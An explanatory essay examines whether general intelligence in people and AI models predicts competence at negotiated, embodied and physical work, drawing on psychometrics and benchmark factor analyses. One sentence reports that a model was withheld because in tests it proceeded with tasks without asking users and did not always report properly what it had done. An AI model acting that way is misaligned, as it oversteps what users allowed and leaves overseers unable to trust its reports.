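# Whether general intelligence is a single axis that carries over to embodied, negotiated and physical tasks

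## The claim that one ability carries over to every task

Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the phrase for machines that can handle many kinds of problem instead of one. The single-axis claim goes further and holds that general intelligence is one quantity that predicts competence across all kinds of task, including tasks very different from the tests that measure it. If so, an AI system that keeps getting better at mathematics, language and programming should also get better at laying cable, winning a permit and running a production line. Otherwise, a forecast that moves from office work to industry needs separate evidence for each step.

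### A battery factory and its jobs

A company that wants to build a battery cell factory has to design the plant, sign contracts with suppliers, get a grid connection, obtain an environmental permit, level the ground and install the machines. Success means something different for each job, and grouping the jobs into four kinds of task captures most of these differences.

A cognitive task produces only information, such as a proof, a program or a plan. A negotiated task succeeds only if another party, with its own interests or authority, agrees. An embodied task requires sensing and bodily movement, as in grasping a connector or walking over rubble. A physical task changes matter at scale, so materials, machines and elapsed time limit the result.

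| Job | Cognitive part | Negotiated part | Embodied part | Physical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Layout, process calculations, drawings | Fire authority accepts the safety plan | Measuring the site | Little |
| Supplier contracts | Comparing bids, forecasting demand | Price, volume, penalties | Inspecting samples | The supplier makes and ships the goods |
| Grid connection | Load study | Utility agrees on capacity and a date | Joining and testing cables | Substation, transformers, trenches |
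| Environmental permit | Impact assessment, application | Authority consents, neighbours object | Sampling soil and water | Little, though field surveys can wait on a season |
| Earthworks | Plan of what to dig and where to put it | Working hours, a place for the spoil | Driving the excavator | Moving the soil, letting it settle |
| Installation | Sequence and tolerances | Machine maker signs off the warranty | Fitting, wiring, calibrating | Cranes, deliveries, trial running |

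The sorting is rough, and a site manager could move several entries, but every job falls into more than one column. Design comes closest to fitting in one, though even perfect drawings are of little use if the fire authority rejects the storage hall. Doing one part of a job well also doesn't make up for failure in another, so an excellent load study doesn't help if the utility has no capacity to sell.

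Different kinds of AI program can do the work in different columns. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and with further training it can answer questions, write code and operate other software. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images as well as text and still produces text. Both produce information, so they can do the cognitive parts directly and draft the letters and offers used in the negotiated parts. Movement requires a policy, which in robotics is the program that turns observations, such as camera images and the angles of the robot's joints, into movements. A pretrained policy has already learned to do this from data, such as recordings of people steering robot arms. Engineers can also train a vision-language model further on robot data to produce a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that starts with what the original model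 had learned about objects and words.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that intelligence carries over can mean any of three things, and good evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

**The correlation version**, the weakest, holds that whoever scores high on one kind of task tends to score high on the rest. Psychologists find this pattern among mental tests and summarise it with a statistical factor called the general factor, or *g*. To test whether it extends to the factory, a researcher would score many people, or many AI models, on all four kinds of task and check whether the same ones score highest on each. Correlations near zero outside the cognitive tasks would count against it.

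Even if models' scores on different tasks were strongly correlated, the best models could still fail at some tasks, because a correlation doesn't measure how well they perform. Suppose ten robots rank in the same order at plugging in a cable as the models inside them do at mathematics, but the best robot succeeds in only 6 trials out of 100. The rank correlation would be perfect, but no robot would be reliable enough for factory work. The correlation could also have an outside cause, such as a rich developer who buys both better text and better robot recordings.

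**The transfer version** is the causal claim that raising one ability raises the others without training on them. A clean test would be to train a model further on mathematics and code, change nothing else, and count the tasks it completes when connected to the same robot as before. If the claim is true, the count should rise. Comparing last year's model with this year's gives much weaker evidence, since developers may also have changed the image, video and robot data used in training. Transfer can also be partial. A better model might order the installation steps more sensibly but drop the bolt as often as its predecessor.

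**The substitution version** could be true even if the other two are false. On this view, enough cognitive ability makes up for any missing skill, because a capable system can learn the skill, build a tool that has it, or hire people. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson described the first route in 2005, when he argued for educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues include his proposal in a table of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They also point out that researchers use "generality" to mean either the capacity to learn any task or the existing ability to perform many tasks on a list. The substitution version requires only the capacity to learn, along with money and time.

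An everyday example supports the claim that one ability carries over to every task. Company directors who cannot weld or drive an excavator often get factories built, because they know enough to choose people who can.

To test the claim, someone would have to give a system a budget and a target outcome, then record what got built, how long it took and who helped. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman has proposed a similar test, a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1,000,000. Delays and refusals that do not decrease as the planner improves would be evidence against the substitution version of the claim. Examples include a queue for grid capacity, the time new ground needs to settle, and an authority that refuses permission. A forecaster has to fix the deadline and the level of ability that counts as "enough" in advance, or every failure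 can be taken as proof that the system was not yet clever enough. Success at one factory may not repeat at a thousand, because a system that hires electricians depends on their skill, and a region has a limited number of them.

### What "can do it" runs together

"AI can build a factory" might mean that a system knows what to do, that it is able to do it, or that it has the permission and supplies to do it. Connecting the factory to the grid shows the difference. A language model may correctly describe how to join a high-voltage cable, but a person or a robot must make the joint. Even after the joint is finished, a skilled electrician cannot switch on the connection until the utility consents and the transformer arrives.

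Some researchers who design measures of AI already draw parts of this distinction. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties and place motor control under one they call generation. They separate knowing from doing by noting that producing a good output is at least partly separable from deciding which output to produce. An earlier DeepMind group separated doing from having permission. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argued that a definition should rest on what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because deployment brings in legal, social and ethical hurdles. This is sensible for a measure of machines, but those hurdles are a large part of the work for the company with the factory.

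The comparison with the director now looks weaker. A director who cannot weld has assets besides judgement: the law recognises her signature, banks lend to her firm, and a regulator knows whom to fine. An AI system would have to obtain these or borrow them from a person. Its developer may also withhold permission. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, halted the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed too much initiative, not because it lacked ability. According to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), the company's head of safety systems explained that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user and did not always report properly what it had done.

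### How "artificial general intelligence" came to mean work at a computer

The phrase *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) once covered embodied, negotiated and physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included "organizing and running a mine or a factory". The hope for such broad ability is older than the phrase. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare (a cognitive task), grease a car (an embodied one) and play office politics (a negotiated one). The "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks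 a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

Most definitions of AGI later dropped physical tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that this happened because it had become obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of tasks a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable tasks a person could do at a computer.

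The change was not this orderly. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term among computer scientists from 2001, described a machine that does the *cognitive* tasks people can typically do before the coffee test was proposed. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which on a plain reading includes a lot of physical work, such as digging and wiring. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

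After comparing nine definitions of AGI, Morris and colleagues made it a principle that the ability to perform physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. One of their reasons was that physical abilities seemed to lag behind the others. That is a fair reason to score the two separately, but it doesn't support the idea that progress in one will lead to progress in the other. The narrowest version is probably the "Turing-AGI Test", which *how to test for artificial general intelligence* compares to the position of a remote worker who has a fully working computer but no webcam.

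*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more systematic approach, scoring AI systems on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and 100% means the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and a single total hides it. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

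More recent work has begun to include physical abilities in general intelligence again. Burnell and colleagues count the control of a body or of robotic actuators among the abilities that a general system should show, although they leave touch out of their detailed list while granting that it could be highly useful in manufacturing. They also say that showing how each faculty relates to real-world performance still requires empirical research. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, makes "physical artificial general intelligence" a separate goal and treats describing a plausible plan as only the beginning. The added adjective implies that the unqualified term no longer includes factory work.

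None of these definitions can settle whether the single-axis claim is true. Under Gubrud's definition, a system must be able to run a factory to count as AGI, so no score earned at a computer could establish that AGI has arrived. Under the remote-worker definition, a score might well establish that, but whether the system can run a factory is a separate empirical question. It is therefore a mistake to use such a score to show that a system is AGI in the remote-worker sense and then conclude that it can run a factory, which follows only under a broader definition such as Gubrud's.

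Recent announcements make that mistake easy. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the new model GPT-6 Astra that he thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra's results are still remarkable. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used features from OpenAI. But the test's organisers cautioned that closed and deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Mitchell had made the related point that a machine may not be able to do in the world what a person with the same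 exam score could do, so the correlations that make a test informative about people must be established separately for machines.

### A premise that forecasts tend to assume

Forecasters assume the single-axis claim more often than they argue for it. Leaving "generality" undefined makes this easier, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat other researchers' observation that most papers do so even when their argument depends on the term.

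Gubrud's own paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is an early documented case. It starts from the possibility of a military production system "fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence" and considers what rival states would do. Gubrud wrote that "superautomation" would transform the cost of weapons, so that a nation's military potential would depend first on its place in the technology race and then on its natural resources, which most nations have enough of. In the battery factory example, the limits would be the cognitive column and the raw materials. Gubrud's ranking leaves out the grid connection, the contracts and the months of installation.

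In fairness to Gubrud, he was writing about security policy, and he expected much of the speed to come from self-replicating molecular machines, a separate technology. He also had less need to show that ability carries over to physical work, because his definition of AGI already included running the mine and the factory. Forecasts of very rapid industrial growth that start from a system tested at a computer can't rely on such a definition, so they need an argument for transfer or substitution, and evidence from tasks that are not purely cognitive.

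## What a general factor is, and how well it predicts practical work in people

Psychologists have studied the correlation version of the single-axis claim for more than a century, beginning with Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904). Spearman, a British psychologist, compared 33 boys at a preparatory school by their places in class in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear and obtained a music ranking for the 22 who took lessons.

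A correlation measures how closely two such rankings agree, from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exact reversal). All 15 correlations among Spearman's six measures were positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) call it the most replicated result in their field.

### Extracting a factor from a table of correlations

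| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music | Loading on *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Music | | | | | | 0.64 |

The correlations are Spearman's. The loadings in the last column follow from them if one assumes a simple model of what makes up a score:

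score on a test = (loading of that test × *g*) + a part specific to the test + error

Here *g* varies from person to person, and the loading varies from test to test. If the specific parts and the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with *g*, two tests can correlate only because both depend on *g*. When all scores are scaled to have the same spread, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

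Correlations among three tests are enough to estimate each test's loading. Classics correlates 0.70 with mathematics and 0.63 with music, and mathematics correlates 0.51 with music. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third cancels the loadings of mathematics and music, which leaves the square of the loading of classics. This is 0.70 × 0.63 ÷ 0.51 = 0.86, so the loading is 0.93. A different pair of partner subjects gives a slightly different answer, so pooling all ten pairs is better. The products of classics' two correlations in each pair add up to 5.17, and the ten correlations among the other five subjects add up to 5.61. The square root of 5.17 ÷ 5.61 gives a pooled loading of 0.96.

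With only six loadings, the model reproduces the fifteen correlations rather well. It predicts a correlation of 0.89 × 0.75 = 0.67 between French and mathematics, which matches the observed value. The largest error is for French and pitch, where the model predicts 0.59 and Spearman observed 0.65.

Squaring a loading or a correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people in one quantity that goes along with differences in the other. On these figures, *g* explains 41% of the variance in music and 92% in classics. The classics figure is too high, because two examinations in classics correlated at only 0.87, and a subject can't share more variance with *g* than with a repeat of itself. Errors of this size are unsurprising with so few boys.

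Spearman also found that similar tests can share more than *g*. Two Latin exercises had something in common that they did not share with two French ones. He also introduced a correction for measurement error, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (how well each agrees with a repeat of itself). When he applied it to general intelligence and general sensory discrimination, he got 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in another, both above the maximum possible correlation of 1. He averaged these with the results of a second formula to get 1.00, and concluded that the two abilities were the same thing. Such corrections also matter a great deal in the evidence on jobs.

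### Four explanations of the same pattern

In 1904 Spearman described what lay behind the factor only as a common "Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later research. Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that he came to think it reflected "mental energy". On this view, a person has more or less of one capacity, and every mental task draws on it.

Godfrey Thomson offered a rival account in 1916, which Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) describe as a sampling theory. In this theory, each test draws on many small processes, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated processes of equal weight, and that one test uses 60 of them at random and another uses 40. The tests will share about 24 processes, which gives a correlation of 24 ÷ √(60 × 40) = 0.49. Multiplying factor loadings of √0.60 and √0.40 gives the same number.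 A factor analyst would find a *g*, though no single process is used in every test.

Abilities might also help each other grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), showed that beneficial interactions between cognitive processes during development can produce a positive manifold without a common source. In a much simplified case, a child's vocabulary settles at its own natural level plus a quarter of her reading skill, and her reading skill settles at its own natural level plus a quarter of her vocabulary. If the two natural levels are uncorrelated and vary equally across children, the finished skills still correlate at 0.47.

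Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's overlapping samples, but in their theory some processes serve many kinds of task and others serve only verbal, numerical or spatial material. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, identify the general processes with executive attention, roughly the control of what one attends to. Overlap in these processes makes all the tests correlate, while the specialised ones make similar tests cluster. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one. Similarly, a cost-of-living index summarises the prices of bread and rent but doesn't cause either to rise.

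Researchers cannot use a table of correlations to decide between these accounts, because each account can produce the same table. They need other evidence, which they could get by following children over several years to see whether growth in one ability precedes growth in another, or by training one ability and measuring the others.

The transfer version of the single-axis claim depends on which explanation of *g* is correct. If *g* is one capacity, increasing it should improve every task that draws on it. If *g* comes from overlapping processes, improving one process helps only the tasks that use it. If abilities correlate because they helped each other grow, improvement in one spreads only to the abilities linked to it. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a lot of transfer or very little.

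### From test scores to job ratings

Spearman hoped that his method would replace arguments about whether marks in Greek show who can command troops. Examiners would instead measure how much general intelligence matters for a post compared with qualities such as "Force of Will, Physical Constitution, Honesty, Zeal". Industrial psychologists have since done much of this by correlating workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings, and they call this correlation the test's validity.

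The best-known estimate of the correlation between general intelligence and job performance is 0.51, from a summary Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, trace it to Hunter's 1983 analysis of an aptitude test from the US Employment Service. For jobs of medium complexity, the original studies had observed an average correlation of 0.28, to which Hunter then made two corrections.

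He first corrected for disagreement among supervisors. Assuming their ratings had a reliability of 0.60, he divided 0.28 by √0.60 and got 0.36. This is Spearman's correction, applied only to the ratings because an employer has to use the test as it is but cares about actual performance.

The other correction was for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high scores, it never sees how low scorers would have done. Scores vary less among its employees than among its applicants, so the test seems to predict less than it really would in hiring. The usual remedy starts from a ratio U, the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired:

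corrected correlation = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and assumed that the applicants for each job had the same spread. This gave a U of 1.5. With r = 0.36, the formula gives about 0.50, close to the published 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues think that this correction was far too large. In about 80% of the studies, the people who took the test already had the job, and in the rest the employer didn't see the scores, so no one was selected on this test. Hiring could have narrowed the spread of scores only if the firm used something else that correlates with the test, such as an interview. That has little effect. If the correlation is 0.50 or less and the firm hires more than one applicant in ten, the spread stays at 90% or more of the spread among applicants. Hunter's figure implied 67%, which would require nearly every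 firm to have used a very similar test and been extremely selective. A later set of 264 studies with the same procedure gave 94%.

So they dropped the correction for range restriction but kept the one for unreliable ratings. After adding two European meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), they got 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives 0.22 for data from this century.

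| Estimate for job performance | Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, medium-complexity jobs | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| Corrected for unreliable ratings | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |
| Also corrected for range restriction (Schmidt and Hunter) | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Revised estimate (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
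| 21st-century data | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

The last column assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50%.

The lower figures are still in dispute. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the case for leaving out the correction. Sackett and colleagues grant that some restriction probably exists and that omitting the correction gives an underestimate, but they expect the underestimate to be small. Raising 0.31 by 10%, about the most they consider usual, gives 0.34, or 12% of the variance explained. That looks more defensible than 26%, since nobody has produced the applicant data that Hunter's correction needed.

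Critics have also objected that the revised figure mixes simple and complex jobs. Many psychologists hold that *g* predicts performance better in more complex work, and Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 applies to the middle of Hunter's five levels of complexity. In the older studies, including jobs of every level lowers the observed average modestly, from 0.28 to 0.25. Disagreement among supervisors may hide part of the effect of complexity, because their ratings are less reliable for complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.60 for simple jobs and 0.48 for complex ones. Correcting for these would raise an observed 0.25 to 0.32 in simple jobs and 0.36 in complex ones.

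*g* still matters. Its correlation with job performance stays positive across hundreds of jobs, which is unusual in psychology, and an employer who hires thousands of people gains from even slightly better predictions. The 90% of the variation that *g* leaves unexplained reflects effort, health, luck and the quality of managers as well as other skills. Still, the highest scorer won't necessarily be the best at the job. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, ranked above the tests in the revised ranking.

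### Joysticks and tracking tests

Jobs mix several kinds of task, so a job performance rating can't show what *g* contributes to movement alone. The US Air Force measured movement more directly, with coordination tests it used to select pilots. Ree and Carretta (1995), in *Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests*, compared 354 recruits on four written tests of words and mathematics and three tests with control sticks. In one, the recruit used both hands to keep a circle on an aeroplane moving around a screen. In another, he held a cross and a bar in place while the computer pushed them away at random. In the third, he tracked a target while cancelling digits as they appeared.

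The raw correlations between the written and the stick tests ranged from −0.01 to 0.23. Correcting for range restriction was justified here because the Air Force had selected the recruits largely on the same written tests, which left their scores with only about a quarter of the normal variance. After correction, the four written tests together predicted a stick score with an average correlation of 0.34, or about 12% of the variance. The average loading on *g* was also 0.34 for the stick scores, compared with 0.82 for the written tests, so *g* accounted for roughly 12% of the variance in the stick scores and 67% in the written tests.

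The stick scores had a second general factor of their own. Earlier authorities had denied that a general psychomotor factor existed, but Ree and Carretta had to include one in their model. It accounted for 29% of the variance in the whole set of tests, compared with 39% for *g*. They stress the overlap between the two kinds of test and expect coordination tests to add little to personnel selection once an employer knows the written scores. Even so, people with the same *g* differ a great deal in how well they track a target, and much of that difference is common to several tracking tasks.

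The recruits sat at a monitor and moved two sticks, which is very different from fitting a cable or walking over rubble. Ree and Carretta also measured the recruits' ability at the time, not how good they might become. Other researchers had found that the correlation between cognitive and motor tests changes as people practise, so a single session may give a poor estimate of the correlation among skilled workers.

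### Bargaining

In their meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) found that cognitive ability predicts negotiation outcomes, as do emotional intelligence and many personality traits. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016) note that these outcomes were both economic and psychological, covering what the parties earned and how they felt. Researchers had long believed that a negotiator's personal traits matter little for the result, a consensus that Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein attribute to an early review based on limited data.

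That supports the correlation version for negotiated tasks, but not in every setting. *Sense and sensibility*, an experiment in which one person played a recruiter and the other a prospective employee, found no relation between general mental ability and the outcome of the negotiation. If that holds for such negotiations in general, general mental ability explains close to 0% of the variance in their outcomes. Negotiators who were better at recognising emotions reached deals with a higher joint value, and their counterparts earned more.

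This last result suggests why it is hard to predict success at bargaining from any trait. When two parties only divide a fixed sum, each can gain only at the other's expense, so if both become equally more able, neither should expect to earn more. Greater ability can help both only when they have something to discover, such as a delivery date that one side needs and the other can easily offer. Even then, the other side may make better use of the discovery. A correlation between ability and profit would also reflect an advantage over the opponents in the sample, which may disappear against better ones. The same is true when AI systems negotiate with each other.

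### What the people in these studies had in common

A correlation reflects only what differs between the people in the sample. Every recruit in the Air Force study had two hands, so having hands explained none of the variance in the scores, although nobody could have moved the sticks without them. Likewise, the workers in the job studies all had the legal standing to accept employment, so the estimate of 0.31 is no evidence of how someone without that standing would do.

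If van der Maas and colleagues are right, part of the modest correlation between reasoning and coordination in people could come from childhood, when children exercise both abilities together and each helps the other develop. A language model that learned mainly from text has had no such childhood, so there is no reason to expect the same correlation in it. This difference may matter as much as the model's lack of a human body. Finding out whether the scores of AI models form a common factor of their own requires data on those models.

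Human data cannot show how much the link between general intelligence and practical work depends on having a human body, because everyone in these samples has one. Researchers correct for range restriction, where a sample varies less than the wider population, by dividing the population's spread by the sample's. Here the sample's spread is zero, so the correction cannot be calculated.

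## The general factor found across AI models

AI researchers can look for a general factor much as Spearman did, using models instead of schoolboys and benchmarks instead of school subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Several researchers have run this analysis since 2023 and repeatedly found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

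### One factor, several times over

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) examined the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face, but many were near copies of each other, so they filtered out those with very similar scores or names. Scores on the tests all correlated positively with each other, and a strong general factor explained around 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The knowledge and reading tests also shared a smaller factor. Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word intelligence, because a high score might only show what a model had learned.

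Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those found in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion, and it explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

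*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest share of variance, 90%, from the smallest sample. It used 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate science. The 90% is the share explained by the first principal component, the weighted average of the scores that varies most from model to model. A principal component also includes some variance specific to single tests, so its share isn't strictly comparable with a factor's.

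The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to specialisation. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers moving from a shared approach of training larger models on more text to trying different designs and tuning models for code. The share was 64% among the four newest models, though that analysis used one fewer benchmark.

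Groups of seven models are too small to establish this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to remove any real correlation, the first component still explained at least 58% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. He could not confirm a second factor in any period with enough models to test, and four were too few. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. Scores near the top of a test vary less, which lowers correlations through the same range restriction that complicates the studies of job applicants. This may explain some of the drop from 92% to 77%.

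Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He concludes that, beneath the general factor, ability in one area comes at the expense of another. Most of the negative correlation is a mathematical result of the subtraction. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of a model's scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer observed −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with coding (0.53).

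### Adding a robot to the test set

Suppose that five written tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. When every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component holds this share of the variance:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

For the five tests, this share is (1 + 4 × 0.7) ÷ 5 = 76%, about what Haznitrama and colleagues found. Adding a sixth test, scored on a robot, that correlates with none of the others would raise the total variance from 5 units to 6, since each test contributes one unit. The component would keep its 3.8 units, so its share would fall to 3.8 ÷ 6 = 63%. Most researchers would still call that a strong general factor. But the component gives the robotic test a weight of zero, so a model's position on it doesn't predict the model's score on the robotic test.

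Counting factors wouldn't reveal the problem. The robotic test forms its own component with exactly 1 unit of variance, which the usual rules discard as too small, so a researcher would report only one general factor. Robotic ability would appear as a second factor only if the set included several robotic tests that correlated with each other. Three such tests with pairwise correlations of 0.7 would form a component with 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 units of variance.

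A factor describes only the tests used to derive it. Its loadings show which tests it covers, but only for tests that someone has run on the same models.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to the sixth test when they gave ten models Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. When the puzzles were shown as images, the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28% and the openly available Qwen3-VL 49%, while people solve about 81%. With only ten models, the estimate is very loose, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, the puzzles require neither a body nor another party's consent. If changing from text to pictures can weaken the correlation this much, it isn't safe to assume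 that benchmark scores predict how well a model controls a robot arm.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets one number

The best-known single score for AI models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds, such as coding and general knowledge. Epoch AI cites this agreement as its reason for building an index around a single capability.

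Averaging raw scores wouldn't work, because no benchmark stays useful for long. Old models never took the new tests, and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method that Epoch AI uses to stitch them together. It treats each model as having an ability and each benchmark as having a difficulty on the same scale, and links them with an S-shaped curve:

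expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. Psychologists call this approach item response theory, and exam boards use it to compare candidates who took different exams.

Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27% on it, and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and the same steepness, the same two models should score 5% and 27%. A third model that took only the harder test and scored 50% gets an ability of 160. It can be compared with the other two on the easier test, which it never took, because their scores on both tests fix the difference in difficulty between the tests.

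The numbers have no natural unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling the scale and halving the steepnesses. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain means only that a model should do better on the benchmarks in the index, by an amount given by each benchmark's curve.

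Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* reported that the index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, these fall into five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model takes many steps with software tools), knowledge and writing. If a robotic benchmark unrelated to these were added, the fitting procedure would give it an almost flat curve, so its scores would barely change any model's estimated ability and the index would look as coherent as before.

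Epoch AI's analyses suggest that a single number leaves something out even among tests taken at a computer. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second, of borderline significance, that is associated with strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and mathematics. Comparing models with people is harder still because, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out, some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so they have no single difficulty that holds for both. That index uses four skill axes to address this.

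An index can be useful without any claim about a hidden cause. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping intelligence from evaluation and measuring generality directly, as average performance over a distribution of tasks. They prove that learning from *n* tasks together tightens the guarantee on a new task's error by a factor of about √*n*. But the proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which is the point in dispute when someone uses performance at programming to forecast performance at cable-laying.

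### Why the scores rise together

None of these correlations establishes the transfer version of the single-axis claim, because models' scores can rise together for other reasons.

Size is one of them. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Using 19 language and reasoning tasks, Kearns predicted each score from the number of parameters and then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict.

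Developers of recent models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. Krakauer made a similar adjustment. Zhu studied 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, and the main analyses use the 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that have a score on every benchmark.

| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
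|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

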